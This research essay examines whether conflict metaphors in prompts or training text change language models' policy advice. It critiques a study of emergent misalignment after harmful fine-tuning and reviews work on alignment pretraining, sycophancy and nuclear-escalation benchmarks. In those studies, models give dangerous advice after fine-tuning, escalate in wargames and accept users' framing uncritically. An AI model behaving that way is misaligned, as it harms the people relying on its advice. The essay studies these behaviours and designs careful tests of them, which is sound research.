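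This could explain the masking result. Words such as "bypass" and "journey" occur in texts on many subjects, unlike the names of drugs, so masking them may move medical advice further from questions about security. Metaphor would then matter only because metaphorical words tend to be general, and masking equally general literal words should have the same effect. Hu and colleagues could check this by measuring the distance between their two masked datasets and the test questions.

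#### One model in several roles

Qwen3-32B identified the metaphors, graded the answers, and was the starting point for the large model in the experiments. A bias in how it processes vivid language could have affected more than one of these steps. For example, a model trained on poems may write more colourful answers, and the grader may score colourful bad advice more harshly than dry bad advice.

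Hu and colleagues checked the grader against people, whose scores were within one level of the grader's at least 90% of the time. This test is lenient, because one level separates "Moderate", which did not count as misaligned, from "Major", which did. The counts of severe answers are more informative. In two sets of 100 answers, people rated 66 and 37 as severe, while the grader rated 54 and 42. The grader made mistakes in both directions, but the difference between the two sets was larger in the human ratings, so the grader's errors may have hidden part of a real effect.

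### Repairing a misaligned model

Metaphors could also affect how well good advice repairs a misaligned model. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned Qwen3-32B on 10, 50 or 100 examples of good medical advice, with either the metaphors or random words masked, and tested each resulting model on 200 questions. With 10 examples, masking the metaphors raised the proportion of "Critical" answers by 47% compared with masking random words. With 100 examples, the proportions were 10% and 9%, a difference of two answers.

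We would expect this pattern if metaphors help both good and bad advice spread. But masking important words in only ten examples could easily make the examples less useful, whether or not the words are metaphors. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, so metaphors may make little difference once a developer has a few hundred good examples.

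In another test, the researchers put good advice in the misaligned model's prompt without altering its weights. They then changed one metaphor in the advice.

| Original sentence | Replacement | "Critical" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness is "a journey, not a two-week sprint" | "a voyage across the Pacific, not a two-week harbor cruise" | 20% → 40% |
| Sharp pain is "your body's warning system" | "your body's dashboard check engine light" | 40% → 20% |

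Hu and colleagues describe the first change as replacing a metaphor of safety with one of danger, and the second as replacing a vague metaphor with a concrete one. They conclude that metaphors can "systematically steer" the repair of a model.

The researchers don't say how many questions these percentages are based on, only that they used the questions to which the model had given nothing but "Critical" answers. The rates of 20% and 40% would fit one and two answers out of five. The two original texts also produced different rates, 20% and 40%, before the researchers changed anything, so swapping one piece of good advice for another made as much difference as swapping the metaphor. A Pacific voyage is also not obviously more dangerous than a journey. Neither pair involves fighting, so the test does not show what a conflict metaphor would do.

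The researchers also found that letting the model reason before answering lowered the proportion of "Critical" answers from 36.7% to 13.3%. They suggest that metaphors in the reasoning are probably responsible, but they did not test this by masking or changing those metaphors.

### Features inside the model

Hu and colleagues used a method from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to see how masking changed the model internally. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers compared the features before and after harmful fine-tuning and picked those that best accounted for misaligned answers.

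They sorted these features into three groups. Global features are associated with harmful answers inside and outside the subject of the training data, and one activates on text about evading detection or controls. Local features, such as one for turning to a trusted adult for help, matter only within that subject. "Intonation" features reflect a style of writing, such as adding notes and warnings.

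Masking metaphors made the global features change less during fine-tuning than masking random words did. The other two groups changed more or fluctuated slightly. This is evidence for the hypothesis because it suggests that the model still learned from the masked text but learned something narrower, which counts against the idea that the blanks merely made the training less effective.

It doesn't show that metaphor was the reason, however. If masking "bypass" removes the idea of evasion, a feature for evasion should change less whether the original text expressed that idea metaphorically or literally. Hu and colleagues also criticise the earlier explanation of emergent misalignment by "persona" features, arguing that a change in a model's internal activity is "a result not a cause", but the same objection applies to their own features.

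The features helped predict harmful answers before the model wrote them. A simple classifier using 50 features was right on 80% of 100 test questions, half of which led to harmful answers, and one using 10 features was right on 75%. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier could be useful for monitoring a model, but its accuracy doesn't show that metaphors influenced the features.

### Why the beast and virus diagram is not a result

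The article's diagram of crime as a "beast" or a "virus" suggests that this method, which compares a model before and after harmful fine-tuning, also explains policy advice. According to Hu and colleagues, "beast" activates less empathetic concepts in the model and so leads to harsher recommendations. They refer to the same method for details, but none of their interventions involved asking a model for crime policies.

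No condition isolated conflict metaphors. The poems contain metaphors of love, weather and death as well as war, and the researchers masked every kind of metaphor the detector found. To isolate the effect of war metaphors, they would have had to mask only those in one copy of the text and an equal number of other metaphors in another.

The measure was also unsuitable for the question. Recommending street patrols and recommending education reform would probably both count as "Insignificant" on the five-level harm scale. A large shift towards enforcement could therefore leave the rate of misaligned answers unchanged. A model that gives more dangerous medical advice also need not prefer harsher policies.

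### Other changes to training text

No other published experiment seems to have varied the metaphors in training text and then measured a model's advice. Some experiments have varied other properties of the text, with better controls.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and recorded how often it chose the misaligned one.

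| Training text | Scenarios covered by the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is good evidence that the content of pre-training text can change which of two actions a model chooses. Part of the effect survived later training. The rate was 34% for the model trained on ordinary text and 9% for the one trained with documents about well-behaved AI, even after all four models went through the same fine-tuning and were given a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour.

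Unlike a metaphor, the documents stated openly what an AI system did and why. Even so, those about bad behaviour had only a small effect, and none on scenarios they did not cover. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. A few more conflict metaphors in pre-training text might also have little lasting effect. Tice and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment arose regardless of which of these texts a model was trained on, whereas Hu and colleagues found far more of it after training on poetry. The two studies varied different things, so these findings do not contradict each other.

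Changing the tone of fine-tuning examples can affect a model's answers too. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on assistants' answers rewritten in a warmer style. Llama-70B's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 73.7%, and from 78.6% to 67.1% when the user expressed sadness.

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes that warmth causes these declines. Its experiments include a model fine-tuned on the same conversations in their original tone, to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The poetry experiment needed a similar control, such as training on the same amount of plain prose.

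In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one belief about oneself, such as being incapable. The models then chose replies expressing that belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on other kinds of question. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions were also about three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to answer "I don't know" to factual questions they had answered correctly.

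The researchers then presented the same sentences in four ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shift was 22.0 points when the sentences were presented as the model's own replies, 16.5 as another person's thoughts, 13.8 as entries in a diary-like record and 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. Two other models showed the same order. These sentences express beliefs openly and contain no deliberate conflict metaphors. But if metaphors behave similarly, a model fine-tuned to talk about "fighting" crime in its own answers would change more than one trained on the same phrase in someone else's words.

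Overall scores can miss such changes. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to be sensitive to particular kinds of framing, including emotional and sensationalist wording. In the settings they call stable, the models were as accurate overall as before but accepted different false claims. Similarly, a model trained on war metaphors might recommend enforcement as often as before, but for different problems.

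Studies of existing training text cannot replace these experiments, but they can suggest what to test. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that law and order, the issue closest to the crime experiments, had the weakest overall stance of the eight policy issues in every dataset except one used to train a model on preferred answers. So if a model strongly favours policing, one-sided arguments in its pre-training text are unlikely to be the reason, which makes other influences, such as metaphor, more plausible.

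A direct test would be to edit the metaphors in pre-training documents and train a model on each version. *Rewriting History* (2025) sets out a general procedure for such edits and applies it to factual knowledge. Adding documents relevant to a fact usually helped models learn it, and removing them usually hindered learning. The computing time required is one obstacle to doing the same for metaphors. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, for each model they trained from scratch. However, they got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them only in the last tenth of training.

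## Designing a test of conflict metaphors on a language model

Researchers could test whether conflict metaphors change a model's advice by giving it the same facts about many policy issues, with and without a war metaphor, and counting how often it recommends solutions that fit the metaphor. Writing texts that differ only in the metaphor and scoring the answers fairly would be harder than collecting the answers.

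### Scenarios and versions

A test could start with 40 policy issues that people sometimes describe as fights, such as drug use, burglary, obesity, inflation, truancy and invasive plants. One issue would not be enough, because a phrase as common in training text as "war on drugs" may not affect a model's answers, while a less familiar one, such as "war on litter", may. For each issue, the researchers would write a short briefing with invented figures and four versions of the opening.

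| Version | Example of an opening | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| War | "Drugs have invaded the city, and it must repel them." | Contains the metaphor under test |
| Rival metaphor | "Drugs have infected the city, and it must recover." | Shows whether another vivid metaphor has the same effect |
| Plain | "Drug use in the city has risen, and it must respond." | Shows what the model recommends without the metaphor |
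| Severe plain | "Drug use in the city is now extremely dangerous, and it must respond at once." | Sounds as alarming as the war version but mentions no enemy |

The main result is the difference in advice between the war version and the plain one, because a mayor would probably use plain wording instead. The severe plain version helps explain that difference. If it shifts the advice as much as the war version does, alarm is enough to explain the effect. If only the war version shifts the advice, the idea of an enemy probably matters. Including both plain versions also avoids the dispute over whether "Crime is a problem" was a fair control.

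To match the two openings for severity, the researchers ask people to rate how serious each one makes the problem seem, and ask the model the same question in separate conversations. They then adjust the wording until the two openings get roughly the same rating from people and roughly the same rating from the model. They need the model's ratings too because a word that alarms people may have little effect on a model.

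The facts must match too. "Invaded" implies that the drugs came from outside the city, so all four versions should say so. After editing their 50 pairs of abstracts, Mohapatra and colleagues reviewed every pair by hand to check that the war and neutral versions had the same scientific content. A stricter check would be to give each version to different readers, ask them to list every factual claim in it, and drop any scenario for which the lists differ.

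Each briefing should come in two arrangements, one with the opening sentence before the figures and one with it after them. The beast and virus metaphors had no effect on people when the metaphor came last, and Hu and colleagues leave the effect of position on models to future work. The same neutral instructions should follow both arrangements, so that a late metaphor is not the last thing the model reads.

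The wording of the final question needs as much care as the briefing. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine open models on questions about law, finance and medicine. In some prompts a misleading premise accompanied a neutral multiple-choice question, and in others the question itself was slanted toward a wrong answer. The models' accuracy ranged from 67% to 85% with the misleading premise and from 28% to 61% with the slanted question. Adding the premise to a slanted question changed accuracy little.

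The main test should end with "What should the city do?" in every version. "How should the city fight back?" should be tested in a separate condition. If the war version contained both the metaphor and the slanted question, the researchers could not tell which had changed the advice.

### Open answers and ranked options

The model writes a recommendation of up to 150 words for half of the prompts and ranks six listed policies for the other half. Open-ended prompts are closer to how people use models and don't suggest policies, but rankings are easier to score. The two tasks need separate conversations because a model that has just recommended treatment clinics may rank clinics first for consistency.

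Before collecting any answers, the researchers run a norming study in which people who take no further part match each policy to the war metaphor, the rival metaphor or neither, and rate how forceful the policy is. The researchers drop ambiguous policies, like the neighbourhood watch option that caused the dispute over recoding. They keep three policies that fit war and three that do not, and describe all six without military vocabulary.

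The test should score how well a recommendation fits the metaphor separately from how forceful it is. A truce with drug users fits the war metaphor but is not forceful, and closing a contaminated water supply is forceful without being warlike.

Some models will put treatment first in nearly every answer, whatever the opening. Comparing only first choices would then miss a change such as raids moving from sixth place to third, so the researchers should also analyse the full ranking. For questions that a model answers in one token without reasoning, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, where the developer makes them available. These probabilities could show a rise from 1% to 3% in the chance of choosing raids, which 50 sampled answers would probably miss.

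Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature to get steadier answers. Suppose a model chooses raids over clinics 55% of the time after the plain opening and 65% after the war opening. At a temperature of zero, it would choose raids every time after both, and the gap would disappear. If the figures were instead 48% and 52%, the gap would grow from 4 points to 100. The test should use the temperature that ordinary users get.

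### Experiments the model has read about

Language models' training text includes descriptions of the best-known psychology experiments and their results. A model given the Addison text could recommend more policing after "beast" because the prompt matches the experiment in its training text and it reproduces the expected answer.

The 2026 preprint mentioned earlier, in which naming a classic experiment changed a model's answers, shows how large this problem can be. Its author gave models five classic experiments, each in its textbook form and in a new form with invented content. The prompt either named the experiment or presented it as a routine task. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on two of the experiments. The framing effect is the difference between the gain and loss wordings in how often the model chose the certain option. Conformity is how often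 the model gave an obviously wrong answer after other participants had done so.

| Experiment and content | Not named | Named |
|---|---|---|
| Framing, textbook | 2 points | 62 points |
| Framing, new content | 2 points | 79 points |
| Conformity, textbook | 0% | 83% |
| Conformity, new content | 0% | 39% |

Naming the experiment therefore mattered more than using its familiar text. But familiar content made a large difference when the prompt named the conformity experiment and described the model as agreeable. In that condition, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46% of textbook trials and 4% of trials with new content.

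These results come from prompts that named the experiment, so they don't show how often a model recognises one without being told. The framing results also come from a single model and one scenario of each kind. Together, the results are still a good reason to write new scenarios, to avoid words such as "experiment" and "framing" in the prompt, and to present each briefing as an ordinary work request.

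The researchers can test the original Addison text separately. If the model's recommendations differ between "beast" and "virus" in that text, but not between similar metaphors in new scenarios, the model has probably reproduced a known result. After the main test, the researchers can ask the model in a fresh conversation whether each briefing resembles a published study, then check whether the effect is larger for the briefings it identifies.

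### Labels and order of the options

A model's choice can depend on whether an option comes first or has the label "A". Oh and Demberg (2025) tested this in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* by having models choose which of two groups of people to save when a self-driving car's brakes fail.

Llama 3.1 70B, the larger and more recent of the Llama models tested, changed 20% of its answers when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)". It changed 19% when the two cases swapped places under the original labels. Only 13% of its answers stayed the same across 16 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. The smaller models were less consistent, and one gave no consistent answers.

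The same model did well on easy questions, such as when one option killed people and the other spared them. With the original wording, it chose to spare them more than 99% of the time. Format seems to matter most when there is no strong reason to prefer either option, as in many policy choices. Models have improved greatly since this study, so researchers should measure the effect of format again in any model they test.

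Oh and Demberg also found that an earlier study of the same dilemmas had not balanced its options. The choice that saved more people was labeled "Case 1" about three times as often as "Case 2". A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to favor saving more people.

With six policies, researchers can use six orders that put every policy in each position once, and combine them with two sets of labels to get 12 formats. Every version of a scenario should appear in all 12 equally often. A fixed order probably wouldn't create a difference between versions by itself, but it could hide one, because a model that always ranks the first policy highest can't show any effect of the metaphor.

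### Graders that react to martial words

When there are thousands of open answers, researchers usually use another language model to classify what each one recommends. An answer to the war version might read, "Launch an offensive against addiction by opening four clinics." The grading model could count this as enforcement because of the word "offensive", although the only measure proposed is treatment.

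No study seems to have measured how martial words affect graders, but graders do make other systematic errors. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed that somebody should or should not take an action in a moral dilemma. Two people coded a sample of 198 responses. A simple count of "agree" and "disagree" had classified 102 of these as endorsing the action, but the coders confirmed only 63. In 13% of the sample, the model's reasoning contradicted its stated decision.

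Elkins and Chun then tried GPT-4o mini as a grader. It matched the human coding on 81% of the 198 responses but never used the categories for uncertainty, refusal or mere permission, which covered 24 of them. In a policy test, a grader like this would record every undecided answer as favoring one policy or another.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, explains that if a grader is equally biased before and after a change to a model, the bias cancels in the comparison. In a metaphor test, the bias may differ between versions, because answers to the war version will contain more martial words, which could affect the grader's scores. Collecting more answers would reduce random error but not this bias.

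To fix this, the researchers remove the war language before grading. A separate model rewrites every answer, including the answers to the plain version, as a list of proposed measures in ordinary language. The example above becomes "Open four treatment clinics." A grader that doesn't know which opening the tested model saw then codes the list. The categories include mixed answers and answers that recommend nothing. The researchers decide in advance how to count mixed answers.

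The rewriting could introduce errors, for instance by dropping a measure or softening "raid" to "visit". Two people should compare a few hundred rewritten answers with the originals and code the same sample themselves. The researchers can also test the grader by adding military language to 100 plain answers, without changing the measures, and running both versions through the whole procedure. Any difference between the two sets of codes is an error caused by the language.

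### How many answers and how many scenarios

If every answer were independent of the others, the calculation would be the same as for people. The earlier figure of 175 people per group for *w* = 0.15 comes from a formula for the total in both groups:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² / *w*² = 7.85 / 0.0225 ≈ 350 answers

The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detection. Smaller effects need far more data. To tell 50% from 55%, the number for each version is

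*n* = 7.85 × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

*evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations of models, uses the same kind of approximation.

Researchers could easily sample 1,560 answers to each version of one briefing, but the answers would show only how the model responds to that briefing, and any effect might come from a single odd phrase in it. To learn about war metaphors in general, researchers have to treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. Mohapatra and colleagues did something similar by using a statistical model that treated their 50 abstracts as a sample from a larger set.

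The following numbers are invented to show the calculation. A model answers 40 scenarios on 40 different issues, 50 times in the war version and 50 times in the plain one. For each scenario, the researchers subtract the percentage of plain answers that recommend force from the percentage of war answers that do. The 40 gaps have a mean of 6 points and a standard deviation of 15. The standard error is 15/√40 ≈ 2.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval is

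6 ± 2.02 × 2.4, or from about 1 to 11 points.

The metaphor probably has an effect in such scenarios, but the effect could be trivial or large. If the researchers wrongly treated all 4,000 answers as independent, and about half recommended force, the interval would shrink to between 3 and 9 points. The error can be larger in practice. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

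Sampling more answers to the same scenarios reduces only part of the spread in gaps between scenarios. When about half the answers recommend force, sampling 50 answers per version adds random error with a standard deviation of 10 points to each scenario's gap. The rest of the 15-point spread, √(15² − 10²) ≈ 11 points, comes from real differences between scenarios. Quadrupling the sample to 200 answers per version would reduce the standard error from 2.4 to 1.9 points. Doubling the number of scenarios instead would reduce it to 1.7 points and require only twice as many answers.

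The next table keeps the invented standard deviation of 15 points.

| Scenarios | Margin of error (95%) | Average gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±4.8 points | 6.8 points |
| 80 | ±3.3 points | 4.8 points |
| 160 | ±2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| 440 | ±1.4 points | 2.0 points |

The best estimate of the gap in people is about 2 points, and detecting a gap that small in a model would take about 440 scenarios. A sensible plan is to run 40 first, measure how much the gap varies between scenarios, and then decide how many more to write. The new scenarios should cover new issues where possible. If gaps for scenarios on the same issue have a correlation of 0.1, 440 scenarios spread over 40 issues provide only about as much information as 220 unrelated ones.

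Different wordings of one scenario are not independent evidence. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and counted each set of six as one unit. Each opening in the metaphor test should still have several paraphrases, so that a scenario's result does not depend on a single phrase.

Kaplan's method also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. The metaphor test can likewise compare two sets of plain openings. If these sets differ by 5 points on average, a 5-point gap between war and plain openings is weak evidence that the metaphor had an effect.

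If the war metaphor has no detectable effect, the researchers should report how large an effect they could have missed. With 40 scenarios and an average gap of zero, the interval would run from about −5 to 5 points. This would rule out an average shift of 15 points but not one of 2. As a further check, the researchers can add "I favour tough policing" to some plain briefings. If even that doesn't change the recommendations, the scenarios are probably a poor way to detect the effect of a metaphor.

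Four versions, two positions and two tasks allow dozens of comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. The researchers should publish one main comparison in advance, such as whether the model's top-ranked policy differs between the war and plain versions when the opening is placed first. They should correct the other comparisons for multiple testing.

### Finding the cause of a shift

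If the model does shift, researchers can test the three explanations set out earlier by changing the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Word association | Structure of war | Inference about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The war sentence describes a film showing in the city, not its drug problem | Gap remains | Gap disappears | Gap mostly disappears |
| "A newspaper says drugs have invaded the city" | Gap remains | Gap remains, perhaps smaller | Gap shrinks |
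| The user adds, "I want the fewest overdose deaths and have no preference between police and clinics" | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks |
| "Besieged" replaces "invaded" | Similar recommendations | Different recommendations | Similar recommendations |

Any change to the war briefing must also be made to the plain one. The sentence about overdose deaths, for example, could reduce support for raids in both. It could also narrow the gap between responses to the two briefings simply by giving the model a clear goal to reason from. A third condition, in which the user adds an irrelevant detail such as a deadline, would at least show whether any extra sentence has the same effect.

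Attributing the metaphor to someone else also complicates the test, because a model may treat a newspaper's talk of invasion as evidence that voters want tough measures. Varying the source helps detect this. If the gap in recommendations is large when a local newspaper uses the metaphor but small when a foreign tourist does, the model may be responding to public opinion rather than the mayor's opinion.

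More than one explanation may be right, so the aim is to estimate how much of the gap each change removes. This takes more data than detecting the gap. Suppose a change cuts the average gap from 6 points to 3, and the gaps in individual scenarios have a standard deviation of 15 points both with and without the change. If each scenario's two gaps are uncorrelated, researchers would need about 390 scenarios to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need fewer if the gaps were positively correlated.

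Researchers can save effort in a follow-up test by using only the scenarios that shifted most in the main test. Some of those will have shifted partly by chance, so their gaps will shrink on a second try even if the change to the prompt does nothing. To avoid mistaking this shrinkage for an effect of the change, the researchers have to collect new answers to the original prompts as well as the changed ones.

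### Two versions of the same training text

To test the effect of metaphors in training text, researchers need to train copies of one model on two collections of text that differ only in their conflict metaphors.

Researchers could begin with news articles, speeches and reports about 20 policy issues. The list of 141 military terms from Mohapatra and colleagues would help find candidate sentences, but a person or a capable model would have to read each one in context. A police "raid", for example, is literal and would stay unchanged. To keep the meaning, the researchers would replace metaphors instead of masking them, and they would rewrite both the version with conflict metaphors and the version without them.

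Suppose an article says, "The council must crack down on litter before it overruns the parks." A language model rewrites this sentence twice, once with a conflict metaphor, "The council must defeat litter before it conquers the parks," and once without, "The council must reduce litter before it spreads through the parks." The two versions go into separate collections. The researchers use rewrites in both because rewriting only the plain collection would also make the two differ in how much of their text came from a language model.

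Both collections must make the same arguments. Human readers should check a sample of pairs and reject any in which one version supports a different policy, makes its claims with more certainty or gives more facts. A third collection that uses a different metaphor, such as illness, would show whether an effect depends on conflict metaphors in particular or on vivid language in general.

The researchers then train copies of the same model on each collection, with the documents in the same order and for the same number of passes. They have to set that number in advance, because results can depend heavily on it. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice, the share of misaligned answers to security questions rose from 2% after one pass to 47% after twenty.

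Next, every copy gets the same fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers, so that it works as an assistant again after training on raw text. These examples should contain no policy advice or conflict metaphors, because either could hide the difference between the copies. Finally, all the copies answer the plain versions of the scenarios. Some scenarios should concern issues covered in the collections and others new issues, to test whether the effect generalizes.

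Here the training run also becomes a unit of analysis. Two copies of a model trained on the same text can give different advice because of random choices during training, and researchers can't measure this variation from one copy, even with thousands of answers. In another invented example, researchers train five copies on each collection, and the share of forceful recommendations varies between copies with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between the collections then has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Detecting a difference of 2 points would take about 35 copies per collection.

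Researchers will probably have to use small models because of cost, and the effect may depend on model size. When Hu and colleagues repeated their masking test on a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-32B, misaligned answers to legal questions fell by only 2.6 points, compared with about 9 for Qwen3-32B, and the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. Testing at least two sizes would give some indication of whether larger models respond more strongly.

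Using known doses, as Kaplan did, would make the experiment more informative. The researchers could put conflict metaphors in none, half or all of the selected sentences and check whether forceful recommendations become more common as the dose increases. They could also train one set of copies on articles that argue openly for force. If those copies recommend the same policies as the rest, the training was probably too weak to test the effect of metaphors.

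All copies should answer both with step-by-step reasoning on and with it off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to other questions did not detectably change until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters. With reasoning off, they grew steadily worse as the share rose. A test run only with reasoning on could likewise miss an effect of war metaphors in training.

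Even a well-run experiment of this kind starts with a model that has already been trained on many war metaphors. If the experiment finds no difference, changing the metaphors in the additional text had no detectable effect, but those in the original training text might still influence the model's advice. To test that, researchers would have to edit the metaphors in the original text and train models from scratch.

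## Model advice on policy when the question is put as a fight

Suppose a city official asks a language model, "How can our city win the war on street drugs? Overdose deaths rose from 80 to 120 in two years, most of them in the eastern districts." A colleague gives the same figures but asks, "How should our city respond to street drugs?" No published experiment seems to have compared a model's answers to requests like these. The metaphor might change which options the model offers, how it orders them, what evidence it cites or what goal it assumes. The table gives invented examples.

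| Part of the answer | Plain question | War question |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Treatment clinics, supervised injection rooms, street patrols | Treatment clinics, street patrols, raids on dealers |
| Order | Clinics first, patrols last | Raids first, clinics last |
| Evidence | Overdose deaths in other cities before and after clinics opened | Arrests and seizures in other cities after raids |
| Goal | Fewer deaths | A city without drugs |

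The order matters because a city with little money may fund only the first item or two. A change in the evidence would be harder to notice, since every figure in both answers could be correct. The goal matters most, because it determines which measures count as successful. A supervised injection room can prevent deaths without reducing drug use, so it may succeed if the goal is to save lives but fail if the goal is to reduce drug use.

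It is hard to predict which of these parts, if any, would change. The official's metaphor is in the question itself, and Kim, Bean and colleagues found that a slanted question lowered models' accuracy more than a misleading premise did. But when Hauser and Schwarz asked people how to "win the war on cancer", the metaphor had no detectable effect on the policies people proposed.

### Advice on real conflicts

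The nearest evidence comes from tests in which models advise governments in military crises. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. In 76 of them, a country with nuclear weapons faces a crisis or a war, and the model recommends one of five responses, from no escalation to a nuclear strike. In one scenario, an enemy's conventional attacks have destroyed half of the country's nuclear arsenal. The researchers put different real countries in the same situation and gave every prompt to every model five times, which produced about 380,000 responses across all 151 scenarios.

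Each crisis had three versions. One had no added sentences. The other two described the situation as a threat to the country's survival and then mentioned a possible nuclear response, a strategic strike in one version and a smaller, tactical strike in the other. The table gives the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons.

| Model | No added sentences | Survival threat and strategic strike | Survival threat and tactical strike |
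|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.8% | 24.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.8% | 17.0% | 15.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 20.9% | 25.0% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.4% | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.6% | 10.7% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.3% | 9.8% | 9.0% |

After correction for multiple tests, only four of the 16 changes were statistically significant, namely both changes for DeepSeek and the strategic-version changes for GPT and GLM. Averaged over the eight models, the added sentences raised the share by 2.6 points in the strategic version and 1.2 points in the tactical one.

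Jensen and colleagues never added the survival sentence alone, so its effect is unknown. The whole increase could come from the other sentence, which highlighted one of the listed options, sometimes as one that decision-makers were advocating.

The choice of country made a larger difference. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. Answers to the same prompt also varied. All five answers to an escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

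Users can easily make such advice less aggressive. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a wargame in which Mistral-7B, a small open model, played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, scored from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. With the original settings, the average score per country was 6.37.

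Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 cut the score by 38%, and lowering it to 0.01 cut it by 48%. Adding a few lines to the prompt, which was about 1,800 words long, also cut the score. A summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%, an instruction to write down a strategy for balancing objectives against risks reduced it by 28%, and an instruction to write down strategies for de-escalation reduced it by 57%.

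These results come from one small model and ten runs per condition. The largest reduction partly shows that the model followed instructions, since the prompt named the kind of strategy to consider. A lower temperature should reduce escalation only in a model that already tends towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives, so a lower score does not necessarily mean better advice.

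Neither study shows how a model responds to a war metaphor. In a nuclear crisis, a threat to the country's survival is a factual claim that, if true, may justify a stronger response. The enemy has weapons and can retaliate, negotiate or surrender. The word "war" in the official's request adds no facts about overdose deaths, and there is no enemy government to deter. A model could therefore be cautious about missiles but favour raids after reading "war on drugs", or the reverse.

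Even within nuclear policy, a model's tendencies on one subject did not carry over to another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

### Should the model accept the fight?

Models usually accept the way a user frames a question. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu et al., 2025) compared eight models with people on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. One user had nearly been hit by a car while longboarding and asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless, while a person replied that fear was a valuable friend.

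These were personal questions, and the models are now old. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested newer models through both the programming interfaces that researchers normally use and the chat websites that the public uses. The websites generally produced more of the behaviours that Cheng and colleagues had measured, including acceptance of the user's framing, though the difference varied between models. Tests through programming interfaces may therefore understate how readily a chatbot would accept the official's war framing.

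People disagree about whether a model should follow the user's frame. The best argument for following it is that elected officials set the goals and advisers work out the means. An official who asks how to win the war on drugs may have won office on that promise, and wants a plan rather than a critique of the metaphor. Elbaum and Panter make a related argument about national security, writing that not all escalation is undesirable and that a model's advice should fit the user's needs in context. A reply can also accept the user's framing and still be correct. When *FIGS* (2026) varied the style of replies, the measure from Cheng and colleagues flagged correct replies as well as flattering ones for accepting the user's framing, so it could not tell the two apart.

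The case for **answering as if the question were plain** is that two cities with the same overdose figures should get the same advice, whoever writes the request. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) argue that a model that changes its answer when a user sounds more certain but gives no new facts is responding to social pressure instead of evidence. The same reasoning would apply to a metaphor that adds no facts. However, an official's wording may be the only clue to what the official wants, and a model that ignores it could give consistent advice about the wrong goal.

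The argument for pointing out the frame is that the official may not realise the phrase implies a goal, just as few readers in the 2011 crime experiments said the metaphor had influenced them. A model could explain that "winning" might mean fewer deaths or less drug use, and that these goals favour different measures, while leaving the choice to the official. But comments on every "fight" and "battle" would soon become tiresome, and nobody seems to have tested whether they change what officials decide.

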